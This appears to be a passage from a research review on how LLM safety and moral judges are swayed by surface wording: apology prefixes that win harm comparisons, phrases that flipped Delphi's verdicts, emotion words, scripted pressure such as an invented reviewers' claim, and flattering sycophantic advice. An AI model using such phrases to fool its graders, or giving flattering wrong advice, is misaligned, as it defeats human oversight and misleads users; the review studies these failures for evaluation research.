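| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +5 | +1 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | −1 | −1 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −17 | −1 | 0.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | +2 | +2 | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 1.6% |

Nine of the eleven judges clearly favoured the apology in the copy test. In the two-model test the shifts were much smaller, averaging about 6 points. Noise can't explain the larger shifts, because no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points when the test was rerun unchanged. The closing offer hardly mattered when the replies came from different models.

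Command R, against the trend, penalized replies with apologies, but the apologies themselves may not have been the reason. It penalized copies with an invented source almost as heavily (−48), and that edit also added a sentence at the start of the reply.

Judges' agreement with human annotators did not indicate which of them were vulnerable to apologies. Command R Plus agreed with the annotators on only 62% of pairs, the joint lowest figure, compared with 67% for GPT-4 Turbo, yet the apology barely changed its judgments. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that merely looks for apologies will agree with the annotators most of the time.

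They also tried a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, three judges with differing biases. The vote was much steadier than a typical single judge, but the apology still influenced it.

All eleven judges date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since retired or replaced them. The highest figure comes from a November 2023 preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The results show that a stock phrase could dominate harm verdicts in widely used judges, but the effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for the judges of late 2026.

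### How one judge can show both 97 and 15

GPT-4 Turbo's two results look as if they describe different judges. A simple model of choice shows how one fixed liking for apologies can produce both. It is only an illustration, with invented values and no ties:

P(edited reply wins) = σ(C + T)

Here σ is the same function that turns a gap between two rewards into a probability. C, the content gap, is how much safer the judge rates the content of the edited reply than that of its rival. It is negative if the judge rates the rival's content as safer. T is the weight of the apology.

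In the copy test, the two replies have the same content, so C is 0 and only the apology affects the result. If T is 4.2, the edited copy wins with probability σ(4.2) = 0.985, which gives a net win rate of 97 (98.5% wins minus 1.5% losses).

In the two-model test C differs from pair to pair. The table keeps T at 4.2.

| Content gap C | Wins without apology | Wins with apology |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
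| −6 | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 76.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| +3 | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| +10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The apology lets a reply beat a slightly safer rival. It has almost no effect when the reply is much less safe, and a safer reply would usually win without it. If the content gaps are spread evenly between −14 and +14, the apology raises the overall win rate from 50% to 65%. Its weight is less than a third of the largest content gap, but when the content is the same, the reply with the apology wins almost every time.

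The range of 14 reproduces the 15 points by design, so the match is not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo works this way. It shows only that the two results are compatible.

The model can also help explain the results for Llama 3 8B, which had half of GPT-4 Turbo's net win rate in the copy test but nearly the same shift in the two-model test. A net win rate of 48 corresponds to a T of about 1.05. For that T to produce a 12-point shift, the content gaps can reach only about 4 in either direction, which would mean that content had little effect on this small judge's choices. Ties may also explain the results, because a judge that rates many of the copies as equivalent will have a modest net win rate even if apologies strongly affect its other judgments.

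The two-model test is more relevant to ranking models by safety, but it is still an extreme case because every reply from one model carried the apology. If only a fifth of them did, a 15-point shift would shrink to about 3 points, assuming the effect is proportional. In ordinary use, most replies that open with an apology also refuse the request, and in those cases the apology points to the right verdict.

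### An apology that is also a claim

The added sentence also states that the chatbot has refused, which is false when harmful text follows. A judge that relies on this false statement makes an error, but not because of a preference for politeness.

The copy test arguably records no error at all. A reply that first tells the user the request is unacceptable might be very slightly safer than the same reply without that warning. A judge that detected the difference would be right to choose the apologetic copy every time, and a net win rate of 97 would show how consistent the judge was, not how much the apology mattered. This defence is much weaker for the two-model test, where the apology changed the outcome of comparisons between replies with different content.

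The closing offer is courteous but contains no claim of refusal, and its effects were small and inconsistent. In the copy test, Claude 3 Haiku favoured it by 10 points, while Claude 3 Sonnet disfavoured it by 17. These results suggest that the claim of refusal affects judgments more than the courtesy does, although the two phrases also differ in position and one stock offer can't represent politeness in general.

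*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of tone and added statements separately. For the two most affected judges, tone alone changed about 2% of verdicts and added statements changed about three times as many, while most judges' verdicts barely changed. If older judges behaved similarly, they probably preferred the apology mostly because of the stated refusal.

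Friendly words can even make a reply look more harmful. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge replies that only agreed to help with a harmful request, along the lines of "Happy to help". Even with explicit instructions to classify such empty replies as safe, GPT-4o gave them an average score of 0.961 on a scale where 1 means harmful. Under another set of instructions, it gave them the maximum harm score every time.

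GPT-4o did not judge these cheerful replies to be safer than they were, so it does not seem to reward politeness itself. The results make more sense if it reacts to a stated refusal or agreement to comply and gives too little weight to what follows. That would also fit with judges rating ethical refusals more favorably than users do.

Tone can still matter when a reply doesn't claim to refuse. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles. They tested guard models, which are trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Human annotators who saw only the rewritten replies gave almost exactly the same labels as before, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

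In a storytelling style, the share of harmful replies missed by the HarmBench classifier rose from 12% to 36%, by ShieldGemma from 50% to 70%, and by WildGuard from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's share fell slightly. A formal news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% but changed the other models' by at most 2 percentage points. The test used only 50 harmful replies, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points. The guard models are also old, either dating from 2024 or built on older models. A storytelling style also changes more than tone, because it can make real instructions look like fiction.

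### Newer judges under rewording and pressure

Several studies from 2026 measure how consistent newer judges are when the wording around a case changes. None repeats the apology test, but they give some idea of how much harm verdicts depend on things other than harm.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, covers nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged safety, toxicity, political replies and whether AI had written a text. The researchers repeated the same question, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, these trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of a model's verdicts, with Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 the highest.

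The judges changed their verdicts much more often when someone argued with them. Up to ten rounds of scripted objections changed 25 to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and another language model arguing against the verdict changed 62 to 91%. Where the researchers knew the correct label, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted objections and 70% of those under the arguing model were for the worse. The most effective scripted opening was an invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict.

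Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected by trivial changes, yet it gave up 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure, so resistance to one reveals little about resistance to the other. A judge that ignores random characters may therefore still accept a false statement, such as the refusal claim in the apology. The comparison is limited because the objections addressed the judge directly after it had given a verdict, while the apology is part of the reply being judged. Judges that score a reply once and receive no objections may face trivial changes but not sustained pressure.

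The researchers also chose borderline cases. In an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The best predictor of which verdicts would change was how evenly the nine judges had split at the start, which did better than whether a single judge repeated its own answer. This is what one would expect from the logistic illustration.

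A mild expression of doubt immediately changed 14% of two-way verdicts but only 0.5% of scores on a five-point scale. Part of that gap exists because a score generally had to move by at least two points to count as changed.

Paraphrasing the reply itself seems to have little effect on harm verdicts. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were fairly steady on two harm benchmarks but much less steady when grading student essays from 1 to 6. The study used only ten replies from each harm benchmark, so one changed verdict moves a result by 10 percentage points.

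#### Rewording the judge's instructions

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used only one set of instructions, and their judges might have treated the apology differently under another. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes in surface wording alone shifted the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

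Most of this variation came from copyright cases, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points. It varied by 5.4 points or less in every other category, and did not vary for harassment. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the results show that the instructions lead to different judgments, but not which version is right.

In a similar study, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and had judges apply each version to records of AI agents' actions. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its noise floor. GPT-5.6-sol, the newest judge, changed its verdicts no more often with equivalent rewrites than with identical reruns.

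A judge should still respond when the meaning of its instructions changes, but the evidence that judges do so is mixed. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with new definitions of safety, such as one under which sexual content no longer counts as unsafe, and found that the judges mostly continued to apply their own definitions.

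The two results may be compatible. Weng and colleagues kept the same list of risks and moved the threshold, and many of their cases were ambiguous. Alloula and colleagues changed what counts as a risk, which conflicts more directly with a judge's training. Telling a judge to ignore apologies could resemble either change, so the instruction needs testing on each judge. GPT-4o gave empty replies high harm scores, contrary to explicit instructions, which is a reason not to assume that telling a judge to ignore apologies works.

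### Separate verdicts on safety, refusal and warnings

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions than which reply is safer, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether that would help. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave enough warnings and took account of the user's culture.

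GPT-4o mini wrote all the replies, which answered two kinds of request. The first kind concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The second asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The table shows how well the six judges agreed on the English replies, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

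| Question | Violence and crime | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did it refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Was it safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Was it helpful? | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Did it explain itself? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Did it give enough warnings? | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Was it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Asking judges a narrower question improves agreement when the answer is visible in the text. The judges agreed closely on whether a reply refused a violent request, and when they rated advice, they agreed more about explanations than about safety. Asking about warnings helped much less, perhaps because judges had to decide for themselves how much warning was enough.

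Refusals are easy to recognise partly because they use stock phrases, and apologies are among the most common. Some of the high agreement between judges on refusal may therefore come from relying on the same phrases. If so, they could all mistake a reply that apologises and then complies for a refusal, and checking whether they agree would not catch the error.

The judges gave the same safety verdict on advice 74% of the time, yet alpha was slightly below zero. Most judges labeled nearly every reply safe, so their verdicts would often have matched by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, labeled most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A high percentage of matching verdicts can therefore hide a basic disagreement about what safety means. Moral advice is probably closer to this category than to violent crime, because the danger lies in the quality of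 a recommendation rather than in openly forbidden content.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice reply in ten ways, including more formal, more conversational and more cautious versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts across the versions 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 85%. The other four judges gave matching verdicts at least 97% of the time, mostly because they rated almost every reply safe.

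These figures combine all ten kinds of rewrite, so they don't show how much tone contributed. Some of the rewrites also made the recommendation firmer or more tentative, and a judge could reasonably find tentative advice safer.

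## Emotion words in the description of an action

Emotional wording can also affect an ethical-quality score when a model rates an action instead of a reply, and the feeling described is that of the person who acted. "I cut my daughter off from the internet" and "Feeling relief, I cut my daughter off from the internet" describe the same act. Equal scores are harder to justify here than for instructions for a crime with and without an apology placed before them, because a feeling may reveal something about why a person acted.

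### Delphi and the happy purpose

An early and widely reported case involved Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdworkers' judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). A user typed in a short description, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's good". On examples held back from training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time.

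The public soon found phrases that changed Delphi's verdicts. GeekWire reported that Delphi called genocide wrong, but called it okay when users added "if it makes everybody happy". IFLScience printed a version of the question about whether the user should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, and Delphi answered "you should". A Verge article excerpted in the AI Incident Database reported that adding much the same phrase made Delphi approve of any immoral act. Another press report in the database describes a milder case, in which Delphi approved of loud music at 3am, despite a roommate's early shift, "as long as it makes you happy".

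Some phrases that weren't cheerful also changed Delphi's judgments. The blog AI Weirdness found that adding "if I really want to" made Delphi condone crimes including murder. It also reported a reader's finding that Delphi rated doing anything "without apologizing" as rude. Like the judges that favoured harmful replies with an added apology, Delphi gave more weight to the mention of an apology than to the act.

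Jiang and colleagues later added their own example, in which Delphi accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". They attribute the error to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. That explanation covers both happiness and jobs, so the weakness wasn't specific to emotion words. A pleasant purpose also didn't always make Delphi accept an action. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

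Another experiment suggests that Delphi did more than detect positive sentiment. A small language model wrote 100 short stories, proposing five candidates for each new sentence, and either Delphi or a sentiment classifier chose one. Human raters gave the stories written with Delphi higher marks than those written with the classifier, both for care towards others (51.3 against 39.3) and for how well things turned out for the characters (64.2 against 51.0). If Delphi had only been measuring positive sentiment, the two sets of stories should have scored about the same.

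The main scholarly critique is *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), in which Talat, Blix and colleagues object that Delphi judges a snippet of text with no other context, and that at best it imitates the people whose judgments it learned from. Both points help explain the failures. In a six-word description, one added phrase is a large part of the information the model has, and crowdworkers had presumably seldom judged descriptions of genocide that said it pleased everybody.

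Talat and colleagues also note that "should" is ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about the speaker's wishes, the speaker's goals or the rules, and they count only the last as an ethical question. A phrase like "if I really want to" makes the first reading more likely. This ambiguity can't fully explain Delphi's approvals, because Delphi also approved of acts when asked whether they were okay.

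Adding "if it makes everybody happy" changes an action's stated consequences as well as its tone, and many moral theories count happiness as a reason in favour of an act. A careful reader would reject the claim, since the victims of a genocide are not happy. Delphi's mistake was arguably accepting an impossible premise rather than rating cheerful words favourably.

The researchers responded by adding filters to correct the output, according to GeekWire. Jiang and colleagues also trained a new version, Delphi+, on 78,131 additional queries from the public demo, with crowdworkers correcting the wrong answers. Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.68% on roughly 8,000 statements about the human rights of different groups, compared with 1.30% for the original. None of those statements gives a happy purpose for an action, so the lower error rate doesn't show whether retraining also removed this weakness.

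By 2025 the team was arguing for adding fixed moral constraints to what a model learns from examples. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 matched the crowdworkers' judgments 79.5% of the time, well below Delphi, but Delphi had trained on judgments from the same collection. Although Delphi was accurate on ordinary examples, a well-chosen phrase could still mislead it.

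### Twelve emotions and seven models

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested newer models with a much smaller edit, which names a feeling without adding a purpose or consequence. (Tianyu Jiang is not the Liwei Jiang who led the work on Delphi.) They took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping those on which people were expected to disagree. They also used the ETHICS benchmark, a collection of moral scenarios with agreed labels, taking 1,008 of its claims about what a person deserves.

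For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one negative emotion (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It then inserted each one using a template ("Feeling joy, I ...", "Out of joy, I ..." or "In my joy, I ...") or an adverb such as "proudly". It was not allowed to explain the feeling. In one situation, the narrator buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

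Seven models rated the original and both edited versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The first two columns of figures give the mean change in score on the contested situations. For the claims about deserving, the last two columns give the share of groups in which the emotion reversed the model's moral ranking.

| Model | Shift, positive | Shift, negative | Reversed, positive | Reversed, negative |
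|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Positive emotions raised the ratings of every model except Gemini 3 Flash, and negative emotions lowered the ratings of five of the seven. The shifts were largest in the two smallest models and slight in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from 2025. Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. This is roughly true, but negative emotions lowered the ratings of Llama 3.3 70B nearly as much as those of the smaller Llama model.

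Individual shifts also varied a good deal around the averages. Under negative emotions, Llama 3.1 8B's shifts had a mean of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 2.29, so many ratings must have gone up. GPT-5.1's shifts had a mean of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.79. GPT-5.1's penalty was less than half as large in points but slightly more consistent, with a paired Cohen's d of −0.30, compared with −0.23 for Llama.

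The pattern also appears in situations where most people agree about the verdict, so indecision over hard cases doesn't explain it. In these situations, Qwen3 8B's scores still moved by +0.97 and −0.64, and Llama 3.1 8B's by +1.18 and −0.87.

The rating prompt may have encouraged the shifts, however. Saim and Jiang write that the models rated each situation independently, but the prompt showed all three versions together. It also instructed the model to consider how much the emotion changed the acceptability, and to write a sentence comparing each edited version with the original. These instructions may have implied that the emotion should affect the rating. In ordinary use, a model would see one version and no such hint. But seeing the versions side by side also makes it obvious that the act is the same, which could help a capable model rate them consistently. The prompt could therefore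 have increased or reduced the shifts overall.

#### The exceptions

Compassion raised ratings the most, and anger and disgust lowered them strongly. But remorse, a negative emotion, raised ratings substantially. Relief often lowered them, and pride and joy could too. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator expected trouble and so knew the act was wrong, while a narrator who expresses remorse admits the wrong and invites forgiveness.

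When the researchers left out the exceptions, relief and remorse, Qwen3 30B's average shift for negative emotions fell from +0.15 to −0.38, and GPT-5.1's penalty doubled to −0.47. All seven models then gave lower scores for negative emotions, though GPT-OSS 20B's reduction was only 0.04 points.

Comparisons between emotions need care because GPT-5.1 chose the emotions to suit the situations. It may have picked remorse for acts the narrator could plausibly regret and fear for acts done under threat. Part of the difference between remorse and fear could therefore come from the kinds of act described.

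### How an emotion reverses a moral order

The claims about deserving come in groups of four that differ only in the reason given. The benchmark labels two of the reasons reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The table shows how a model might rate the four claims. The ratings are invented, but the group averages for the original and for sadness match an illustration by Saim and Jiang.

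| Reason given | Label | Original | Feeling joy | Feeling sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's our anniversary | Reasonable | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| It's my birthday | Reasonable | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| His brother died | Unreasonable | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I cheated on him | Unreasonable | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The quantity of interest is the gap between the averages:

G = mean rating of the reasonable claims − mean rating of the unreasonable claims

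In the original, G = 5.5 − 3.0 = 2.5. With joy, it falls to 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. The model still ranks the claims correctly on average, but separates them less. Saim and Jiang call any reduction in the size of the gap a collapse. With sadness, G = 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5. This is also a collapse, but the sign has changed too. The model now rates the unreasonable claims higher, which is a reversal of moral order.

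G changes only if the emotion affects the two kinds of claim differently, since adding the same amount to all four ratings would leave G at 2.5. In the study, positive emotions mostly raised the ratings of unreasonable claims more than those of reasonable ones, and negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. The limits of the scale probably explain some of this, because a claim rated 6 can rise by only one point and a claim rated 2 can't fall far.

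The most quoted result, that emotion reversed moral judgments in up to 20% of cases, comes from Llama 3.1 8B with negative emotions. Each case is a group of four claims, so 20% is about 50 of 252 groups. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 3% to 4%, or 8 to 10 groups. Saim and Jiang don't report rerunning the unedited claims, and groups with a small original gap could change order by chance, so the lowest rates may be no higher than random variation would produce.

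Their formula also compares the new order with the model's original order, not with the correct labels. If a model first ranked a group wrongly and the emotion corrected the ranking, that would count as a reversal. So would a tie after the edit, if the formula is applied literally. The rates therefore measure how often emotion changes the order, which is an upper limit on how often it makes a correct order wrong.

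Collapse rates are much higher, at 18% to 52% for positive emotions and 30% to 58% for negative ones. They are less informative, though, because random variation in ratings would shrink gaps about as often as it widened them. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest collapse rate, 58% with negative emotions, but reversed the order in only 4% of groups, so most of its collapses must have been too small to change the ranking.

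### When a feeling is moral evidence

A defender of the models could object to treating these changes in rating as faults, because feelings are evidence. Suppose a man writes that he shouted at his son. If he adds that he feels remorse, a reader learns that he knows he did wrong and may be less likely to do it again. If he says he shouted with joy, that is disturbing. Court judges and friends also take remorse into account.

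The answer depends partly on what the score is supposed to measure. The man's remorse is relevant to how much to blame him and what to expect of him. It is less clearly relevant to whether shouting at the boy was acceptable, which is what the models had to rate. If a score reflects both the act and the character of the person who did it, remorse will change the score even if nobody made an error.

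The objection is stronger when the edit adds a motive. Saim and Jiang wanted feelings that were not directly tied to the act, but the template "Out of compassion, I ..." makes compassion the reason for it. If someone refuses to lend a friend money, doing so out of compassion suggests a worry such as the friend's gambling, while doing so out of anger suggests spite. A reader could reasonably rate the two refusals differently. Compassion had the largest positive effect of the twelve emotions, and some of that effect may come from the motive.

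Saim and Jiang also had four human annotators rate 100 of the contested situations in all three versions, on the same scale. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 for the versions with a positive emotion and 4.07 for those with a negative one.

| Annotator | Shift, positive | Shift, negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |

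Only the first annotator's ratings, like those of most of the models, rose for positive emotions and fell for negative ones. Saim and Jiang take this as evidence of an "alignment gap" between models and people. The gap is clear for Qwen3 8B, whose ratings moved by more than a point in each direction, but much less clear for the other models. The annotators' average rise for positive emotions, 0.20 points, is larger than GPT-5.1's. For negative emotions, Qwen3 30B and GPT-OSS 20B showed a small rise, as the annotators did. The annotators' rise comes mostly from one person; the other three average +0.04.

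The human ratings for remorse support the objection. All four annotators rated acts done with remorse as more acceptable, so people share the models' apparent paradox. The models consistently gave lower scores to acts done with anger, but the annotators' average shifts ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6. If anger were clear evidence against an act, the annotators should at least have agreed on the direction, so the models seem to apply a general rule where people disagree.

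The human data can't show much more than this. With 100 situations and six negative emotions, each emotion would have appeared about 17 times if GPT-5.1 used them equally, which is very few for comparing averages. An average near zero could mean that an annotator ignored the feelings, or that the annotator used them carefully and marked some acts up and others down. Even a large, unanimous panel would show only that people treat a feeling as evidence, not whether they are right to do so, which is the question here.

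### A feeling in the text and a state in the model

Emotional wording could change a rating in two ways. The model may infer something about the narrator from the emotion expressed, or the wording may put the model into a state that affects all its judgements. "State" here means a pattern of internal activity or an adopted role, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied the second possibility directly. They left the moral cases unchanged and induced an emotion in the model. In one method, they prompted the model to take on a feeling. In the other, they added a direction for the emotion to the model's hidden states as it generated its answer, much as Xu and colleagues did for other cues. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families and ranged from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.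 Some could reason before answering.

In the moral test, the models read short cases about harm, unfairness and impurity, such as a man who eats his dog after a car has killed it. They then rated statements about each case from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and deserved punishment into a condemnation score, and the ratings for harm and bad consequences into a harm score. Inducing disgust raised condemnation across the cases, but the models still condemned the more harmful acts more strongly.

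Anger had a similar effect on legal blame. The cases involved negligence or dishonesty, such as a salesman who sells a car with a defect he knows about. When models reasoned first and the researchers altered their hidden states, anger tended to increase blame and recommended punishment. With reasoning switched off, the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some models. Reasoning seems to have helped anger influence the verdict, though it is often assumed to protect a judge against irrelevant influences.

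The two methods affected the models' reasoning differently. When prompted to show an emotion, a model kept a neutral tone and used the emotion as a premise, along the lines of "the user wants me to show fear, so I should avoid the gamble". Tak and colleagues call this thinking about emotion. When its hidden states were changed, the reasoning itself sounded emotional, which they call emotional thinking. The prompted results may therefore reflect a model's prediction of what an angry or disgusted person would say. Changing the hidden states comes closer to inducing an emotion, though the researchers suspect that their direction for anger may also include moral outrage. In a test on welfare payments, that direction made models more generous to people in need, whereas anger usually makes people less generous.

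In Saim and Jiang's experiment, remorse raised ratings and relief often lowered them, so in these cases at least the models were probably responding to what the feeling implied about the narrator. If negative words simply made a model harsher, remorse should have lowered ratings, as anger and disgust did. The penalties for anger and disgust fit either explanation, because these emotions could make the narrator look worse or make the model judge more severely.

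To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher could place an angry narrator's act just before an unrelated act by somebody else and have the model rate only the second. The rating should fall if the anger induces a state in the model, but not if the model only makes an inference about the first narrator. An induced state would be more worrying when a judge scores many replies in one long prompt, because one furious message could then lower the scores of nearby replies.

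## The same moral advice given warmly or coldly

Remorse in a story can be evidence about the person who acted, but an adviser's tone is not evidence about the case, so a judge has less justification for letting tone change the score of a moral recommendation. The closest thing to a direct test is in an appendix to the September 2026 paper by Pulipaka and colleagues. They had GPT-5.6-Luna answer personal and moral problems in different tones and with different conclusions, then scored the replies with the FIGS judge, which is an open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, given instructions that the researchers wrote.

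### A warm opening with opposite conclusions

The prompts come from the benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice introduced in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The first experiment used 50 of them: 20 open questions about life and relationships, 20 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 10 requests for support with a relationship. Each prompt has a reference conclusion that its facts warrant.

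Luna wrote two replies to every prompt from a fixed template:

reply A = O + B + warranted conclusion

reply B = O + B + endorsement of the user

O is one warm sentence of acknowledgement, and B is two or three sentences about what the facts show and which trade-off matters. In one case, the parents of a newborn won't let the grandparents hold the baby because they refused flu shots, but give priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated. Reply A accepts the demand for vaccination but objects to the ranking because it turns a health rule into a test of loyalty. Reply B sides with the parents on everything.

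The FIGS judge failed none of the 50 A replies and 48 of the 50 B replies, so bad advice didn't pass just because it opened warmly.

However, the B replies have other faults besides reaching the wrong conclusion. This one calls the user an incredible parent and the grandparents selfish, so a judge could fail it for flattery without working out what the right advice is. A calm endorsement with no praise, such as "Your rule is fair as it stands", would have been a harder test.

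### Five right answers and a flattering one

In the second experiment, the researchers told Luna to answer the same 50 prompts in six styles. Five of the styles kept the reference conclusion, and the sixth agreed with the user regardless.

| Style | Wording in the newborn case | Failed by the FIGS judge |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, right | "protecting a newborn during flu season is stressful" | 3 of 50 |
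| Cold, right | "parents set infection-control rules for infants" | 5 of 50 |
| Direct orders, right | "keep the no-hold rule" | 5 of 50 |
| Hedged suggestions, right | "you might offer supervised visits" | 0 of 50 |
| Within the user's own goal, right | "explain that holding is reserved for vaccinated adults" | 5 of 50 |
| Flattering, wrong | "you are an incredible parent" | 41 of 50 |

A reply's conclusion affected the judge's verdict far more than its tone did. The judge failed 82% of the flattering replies and 10% of the cold or direct ones. It therefore did not make the mistake shown in the invented example of the scraped car, where a warm reply with bad advice outscored a blunt reply with good advice.

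Three warm replies and five cold ones failed, a gap of only two. By Fisher's exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large is 0.71. A paired test suits the design better, because both styles answer the same prompts, but Pulipaka and colleagues don't report which prompts failed. Depending on how many prompts failed in both styles, the paired test gives a probability between 0.50 and 0.73. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that this judge marks cold advice down.

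The result doesn't rule out a penalty for coldness. A 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of the cold replies to 16 points in favour of the warm ones. With three warm failures, the judge would have had to fail 11 cold replies for the difference to be statistically significant at the conventional level. If the true failure rates were 6% for warm replies and 10% for cold ones, a good chance of detecting the difference would take roughly 700 replies in each style.

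Among the right answers, hedged suggestions had no failures and three other styles had five each, which is the largest gap between styles. The p-value for that gap is 0.056, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but picking the largest of several gaps makes a low p-value more likely. The result is at most very weak evidence that hedging helps.

The judge's instructions also make this a lenient test. The failures in the table appear to come from its sycophancy score, for which the judge is instructed to ignore warmth, empathy and helpfulness. GLM seems to have followed that instruction, unlike the judges that kept applying their own definitions of safety when Alloula and colleagues gave them new ones. But nobody tested the same replies without the instruction, so the result doesn't show how GLM would score cold advice by default.

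The scale also leaves little room for tone to affect the score. It runs from 1 to 4, where 1 means no sycophancy and anything higher is a failure. Two replies with no sycophancy both get a 1, even if the judge would consider one much better advice. An overall score for moral quality could reflect that difference, but none of these experiments includes one.

Some of the 18 failures among the 250 right answers may have occurred because Luna didn't follow its instructions to reach the reference conclusion. Luna also wrote all the replies, and another model's cold replies may be milder or harsher.

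### Why ELEPHANT counts warmth against a reply

When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same replies through ELEPHANT's own scorers, tone had a large effect on the scores, but in the opposite direction to the one people usually worry about.

Cheng and colleagues base their benchmark on the idea of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. The sociologist Erving Goffman introduced the idea, and Brown and Levinson's politeness scheme builds on it. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding anything that challenges or imposes on them. Cheng and colleagues call too much of either "social sycophancy". Three scorers, each a judge that answers yes or no, look for signs of it in a single reply:

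- **Validation:** the reply affirms the user's feelings or perspective.
- **Indirectness:** it hedges or makes suggestions where it could give clear guidance.
- **Framing:** it accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them.

A model's score on each is its average difference from people:

S = average over prompts of (s_model − s_human)

Here s is 1 if the scorer finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 means the model validates, hedges or accepts the framing as often as the people who answered the same questions did.

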